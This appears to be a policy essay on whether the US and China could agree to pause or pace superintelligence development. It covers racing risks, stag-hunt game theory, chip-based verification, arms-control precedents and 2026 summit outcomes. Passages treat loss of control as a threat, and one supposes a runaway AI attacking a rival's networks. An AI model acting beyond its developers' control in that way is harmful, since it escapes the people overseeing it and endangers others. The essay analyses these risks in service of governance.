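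- The front-runner hides its progress. This is hard for a project that needs enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many well-known scientists.
- The rivals think they can still win. The race is then so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

Better security can protect the front-runner's lead by stopping spies from stealing its work, but it does not solve the problem, because rivals that can't steal the work have more reason to attack.

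The second danger is loss of control, which is both more likely and more harmful if AI can give one country a decisive advantage. To gain that advantage, a country's AI must beat rival AI that is almost as good. This probably requires capabilities to improve extremely fast, since slower progress would let rivals keep up or interfere. Such fast progress would leave developers little time to find new methods of control when the old ones stop working. Losing control of an AI that could defeat every army would also do more harm than losing control of a weaker one.

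A country that avoided both dangers would still face the third, which is that the few people in charge of its AI could take power at home.

The link between speed and loss of control is the most convincing part of this argument. The risk of war is less certain, since leaders would have to notice the danger and believe that an attack would work. Burdette and Demelash consider such a war unlikely. The third danger should worry citizens, but it may not deter officials who expect to be among the few in charge.

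Even if all three dangers are large, a government may race because it thinks its rival will race anyway. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States weighs a 10 percent risk of losing control against a 20 percent chance that China builds a superintelligence. An agreement would change the American decision only if it cut China's chance below 10 percent. The case for cooperation therefore depends on how far each side can trust the other to comply.

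### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a "trust dilemma", another name for Jervis's stag hunt. People who think cooperation is naive usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. The two games can differ in a single payoff. The table shows one country's payoffs on an invented scale.

| | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
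| **It holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **It races** | 4 in a prisoner's dilemma, 2 in a stag hunt | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 4, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1, though both could have had 3. If racing alone is worth only 2, the better choice depends on q, the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back has an expected value of 3q and racing has an expected value of 2q + (1 − q), so a country should hold back whenever it thinks q is above one half.

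The three dangers are reasons to think racing alone is worth less than it seems. Suppose building superintelligence is worth 5.5 on the same scale if war, loss of control and a coup are all avoided, and 0 if any of them happens. A government that sees a 90 percent chance of avoiding each disaster has a 73 percent chance of avoiding all three, so racing alone is worth about 4 to it. If it sees a 70 percent chance of avoiding each, the combined chance is 34 percent, and racing alone is worth about 2. Two governments with the same aims could therefore be in different games because one has more confidence in its engineers.

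The confident government in the example faces a 27 percent chance of disaster and would still race against a rival that held back. So a "non-negligible" probability of disaster is not always enough to make both countries prefer restraint, contrary to what Katzke and Futerman write.

They are right, though, that countries need less trust when they have more to gain from joint restraint. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one holds back, their table gives it 2 and its rival 0, but their reasoning requires the reverse. With that correction, holding back has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in nine.

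Verification, the means by which each side checks that the others keep an agreement, can make restraint pay even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a country that catches its partner cheating starts racing again at once, so that a detected cheat gets 1 instead of 4. If d is the chance of detection, cheating an honest partner is worth

4(1 − d) + 1d = 4 − 3d

Restraint is worth 3, so it pays once d is above one third.

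In practice each country will also doubt that its partner is honest. Suppose a country that catches its partner cheating gets 1 instead of 0, because it can rejoin the race in time. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance that the partner is honest is above (1 − d)/2 in the stag hunt and above (1 − d)/(2d) in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Chance of detection | Trust needed in the stag hunt | Trust needed in the prisoner's dilemma |
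|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 50% | No amount is enough |
| **40%** | 30% | 75% |
| **60%** | 20% | 33% |
| **80%** | 10% | 13% |

If inspection is good enough, it hardly matters which game the two countries are in. But the more a lone winner stands to gain, the better the inspection has to be. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, the chance of detection would have to be above 78 percent, even with a partner known to be honest. Detection also has to come early, because a country can do nothing about a secret project that has already succeeded.

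### What inspectors would check

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so most proposals start with them. The most detailed is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have governments find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor how their owners use them.

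The draft would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs of more than 10²². The limits are strict enough to have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Those chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

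The limit on chips reinforces the limit on training. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a developer might achieve 40 percent in practice. At that rate, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. People with small unmonitored clusters could do a lot of ordinary research but could train a large model only very slowly.

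No single method of checking would be enough. The table lists the main ones.

| Method | What it could reveal | How a cheat might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip records** | How many chips left the factory and who has them | Smuggling, or hiding chips bought before the agreement |
| **Data-centre inspections** | Whether chips are training new models or running old ones | Using sites the inspectors do not know about |
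| **Monitoring built into chips** | The same, with fewer visits | Tampering with the chips |
| **Evaluators embedded in companies** | How a company trains its models and what unreleased ones can do | Moving the forbidden work to another team or place |
| **Whistleblowers** | Secret projects and false records | Small, loyal teams and threats of punishment |
| **Intelligence** | Large sites, unusual power use and suspicious purchases | Small or disguised sites |

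Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, because tamper-resistant monitoring is still in development. Amodei's plan would begin with embedded evaluators, who can see things that counting chips would not reveal, such as a new training method.

Imperfect methods can catch more violations in combination. Two independent methods that each catch a fifth of violations would together catch 36 percent, just above the one-third threshold in the first game. But the methods would often fail together, since a government that hid a site well enough to escape inspectors would probably also have chosen its staff carefully.

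A ban would also be easier to check than a slowdown, because a training run is either above a limit or below it. To check a slowdown, inspectors would have to judge how fast capabilities are growing inside a country's laboratories, and the two sides would first have to agree on how to measure that growth.

### Secret sites, better algorithms and military exemptions

A secret site could be small. With 1,600 H100s, which would cost about $50 million at the same price, a government could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 18 days. The chips would use roughly two megawatts of electricity, too little to stand out on a national grid. The run would clearly violate the agreement, but it would not produce superintelligence with the methods of 2025, when the largest runs took more than a hundred times as many operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same site five years. To go much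 faster, the government would need tens of thousands of chips, which are far harder to buy, power and hide.

Better algorithms weaken that protection. If researchers cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, then after four years a run of 10²⁴ operations could do what now takes 8 × 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban is the hardest part of their draft to enforce, because a new algorithm can fit on a sheet of paper. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, publications and whistleblowers, and a laboratory that had automated most of its research would employ fewer people who might talk.

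Another difficulty is that armed forces will want to keep using AI without letting foreigners see how. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a 2020 article by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that Katzke and Futerman draw on, identifies this as the main obstacle to arms control in general. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn how to defeat it. If no form of inspection meets both conditions, rivals prefer to keep arming.

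Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later added that agreements work best when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and when it is not integrated into the rest of the economy and armed forces. AI in general fits both conditions poorly. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would fit them well, because it would need the largest data centres and nothing would yet depend on its product. They suggest keeping such data centres separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the data centres without seeing the military systems.

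This distinction is less clear than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Companies train their strongest models to sell to customers, including armed forces, and use the same models to speed up their own research. Katzke and Futerman admit that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with much less computing power. And if a treaty exempted military data centres, any government that wanted to cheat could put its project in one.

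Under New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic weapons, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. A chip that reported how much training it had done, without revealing the data or the model, would similarly let inspectors check compliance with an AI agreement without exposing secrets.

### From the Baruch Plan to missile treaties

The first attempt at nuclear arms control failed over trust and timing. In June 1946, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with uranium mining. The authority would have inspected all countries and punished violators, and no great power could have vetoed the punishment. The United States would have given up its bombs only after these controls were working.

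The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which all states would ban and destroy atomic weapons before discussing controls. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans would have had to destroy those bombs under the Soviet plan before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. While the talks continued, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini and Soviet scientists worked on their first reactor. The United Nations commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

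Later agreements required less. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. Each used satellites to count the other's silos and submarines, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and for the first time let each other's inspectors into missile bases and factories. That treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of building a missile the treaty banned.

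The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a vast secret weapons programme in laboratories that could pass for civilian ones. This is what one would expect on Vaynman and Volpe's account, since medical and military work on germs look much alike. Civilian and military AI research are also hard to tell apart, although AI chips are much easier to count than bacteria.

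By the 1970s each superpower had so many well-hidden warheads that its rival could not have won a war by secretly building another hundred missiles. Each could tolerate some doubt about whether the other was keeping to an agreement, because cheating brought little benefit. If superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, a single secret project could be enough to win, and governments would be in a position more like that of 1946.

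Negotiators of an AI agreement have one advantage over those of 1946, because nobody has superintelligence yet and so no country would have to hand over a weapon it already owned. The United States would still have to give up its technological lead, a loss that Scher and colleagues accept, and China would have to give up its hope of overtaking the United States.

Governments are out of practice at this kind of bargain. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. In November, Trump, Xi and Putin reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks in Shenzhen, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026), but their declaration included no new arms-control agreement.

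### Calls for a pause, a ban and pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. If they did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk founded his own AI company that year. The letter started a public debate, but it gave no company any assurance that the others would stop.

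The institute's statement of October 2025 dropped the fixed period and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The signatories ranged from Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Andrew Yao also signed, so it had at least some support among leading Chinese scientists. But the statement was only a few dozen words long, and it left open who would decide that the conditions had been met and how anyone would enforce the ban.

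MIRI's draft, published the following month, addressed those questions. It proposed a halt that might last for decades, though people could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist, and they include a version that governments could adopt in stages. They also expect that progress in AI could make their limits inadequate. The models of late 2026 are much more capable than those of 2025, so a treaty signed now would start from a more dangerous point than they planned for.

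In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter urging the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the ability to slow down and did not demand that anyone do so immediately. The signatories know the technology well, and many of them would lose money in a slowdown, so their concern is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

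The Institute for Progress (IFP) reads the letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that having the option to pace development is a good response. IFP thinks the evidence for the first claim is fairly strong. AI can complete steadily longer software tasks, and in a simple forecast by METR, AI does over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. It was less clear whether automation had already sped up progress, since Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP considers the other two claims plausible but hard to measure, and criticizes the letter for giving no specific support for any of the three.

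IFP's main criticism is that "pacing" is vague and could describe many different policies. IFP would have governments decide in advance which kinds of automated research would become too dangerous, and at what point. If a company crossed such a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or to applying existing AI. Under this plan, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

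This version is easier to accept because developers would slow down only if the danger appeared. But it postpones the hardest decision until there may be little time to make it. If progress had sped up tenfold by the time a threshold was reached, a two-month argument over whether to act would allow as much progress as 20 months did before. Other countries would also need to agree to similar thresholds, since otherwise an American company that shifted its chips to safety work would be slowing down alone.

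Many of IFP's 23 recommendations would be useful whichever policy governments chose. They include a consortium to develop verification technology, prizes for breaking or improving it, and a data centre designed from the start so that outsiders can verify what happens there. IFP also wants Washington to use its dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress, but it recommends stricter controls on chips and distillation to give the United States more time and leverage. Leverage can help in a negotiation, but the Chinese researchers who objected to Amodei's plan complained about this same combination of cooperation and containment.

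### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments entered their 2026 AI talks with quite different ideas of what the talks were for. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) found that the United Nations forum on AI was making progress while the two countries drew further apart.

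Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's official list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a communication channel for AI incidents and an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, whose next exchange is due in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

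Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House announced the same dialogue and channel but called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The American fact sheet states that both sides agreed to use that term for AI, while the Chinese list uses only "AI". The difference may be trivial, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. But a treaty would need to define exactly what it restricted, and the two governments have not yet settled on a term.

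Foreign Minister Wang Yi described a slightly broader understanding in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), saying the two leaders also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit brought no major breakthrough, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

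Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel limited to dangers that both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft by third parties. It would carry routine messages as well as urgent ones so that officials stayed in practice. The channel would be most useful in a stag hunt, where the problem is mistrust. For example, if a runaway Chinese AI attacked American networks, a quick and honest warning could keep the United States from treating it as an act of war. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel also cannot help if nobody answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

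Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than what Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

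The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not confirm the agreement Bessent described. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, but it mentions no agreement about military decisions. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Bessent may have described a real but informal understanding, or he may have made Xi's general remark sound more specific than it was.

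BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but Xinhua's account of the talks doesn't mention this. At the same gathering, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that he acknowledged harmful elements that needed careful management. It also reports that the Chinese foreign ministry recorded his call for cooperation on superintelligence. Trump seems willing to deal with Xi directly but not to accept rules from an international body.

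None of these commitments would slow AI development. A government could keep a human in charge of every major military decision and still build superintelligence as fast as possible. If its AI designed a way to disarm a rival, the pledge would require only that a person approve the attack. Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead, and three days before the summit the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

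Still, these talks could lead to larger agreements. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first limited their missiles. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. An agreement to test verification methods together would be a much better sign than another statement of principle, because it would show that both governments were preparing for limits they might one day accept.

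### Who would enforce an agreement

In the games above, the only punishment for cheating is that the other side starts racing again. Two countries of roughly equal strength could enforce an agreement this way without any authority above them. Katzke and Futerman think that once leaders understood the dangers of a race, they would need little other enforcement.

That might work between the United States and China, but it would not stop a third country. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement limited to those two would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next-closest developer caught up with the present frontier. They propose offering other countries security and access to AI for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions on those that refuse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, went further in Time in 2023, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue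 data centre by airstrike. Enforcing the agreement this way would mean relying on the kind of attack it was supposed to make unnecessary.

An enforcer strong enough to stop every other country from building superintelligence would be alarmingly powerful. It would know where all the large data centres were, could forbid other countries' research, and might claim that it needed the best AI for itself to catch cheats. If one country controlled this body, the others would have given up the race and still ended up under the kind of domination they were racing to avoid. Stalin similarly feared being outvoted under the Baruch Plan.

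Scher and colleagues would put the agreement under an executive council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. Each would collect its own intelligence on the other, so neither would have to trust a neutral inspector. This arrangement guards against domination by one country, but every other country would have to follow rules written by two governments. Most states accepted a comparable bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five countries keep nuclear weapons and subjected the rest to inspection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

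Officials who track chips and question researchers could also use those powers against political opponents at home. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more. One of IFP's criteria for any policy is that it should not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. The risk of misuse would be smaller if inspectors could measure how much computing a data centre had done without seeing what its customers were doing.

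A country might also obey the agreement for years and then leave. Nuclear inspectors worry about "breakout time", the time a state would need to build a bomb after it decided to. Suppose a country with many monitored chips could build superintelligence nine months after expelling the inspectors, and its rival would need a year. Even if the rival started at once, it would finish three months after the first country. Negotiators could lengthen the breakout time by limiting how many chips each country keeps, but that would leave fewer chips for the medical and commercial AI that Scher and colleagues want to preserve.
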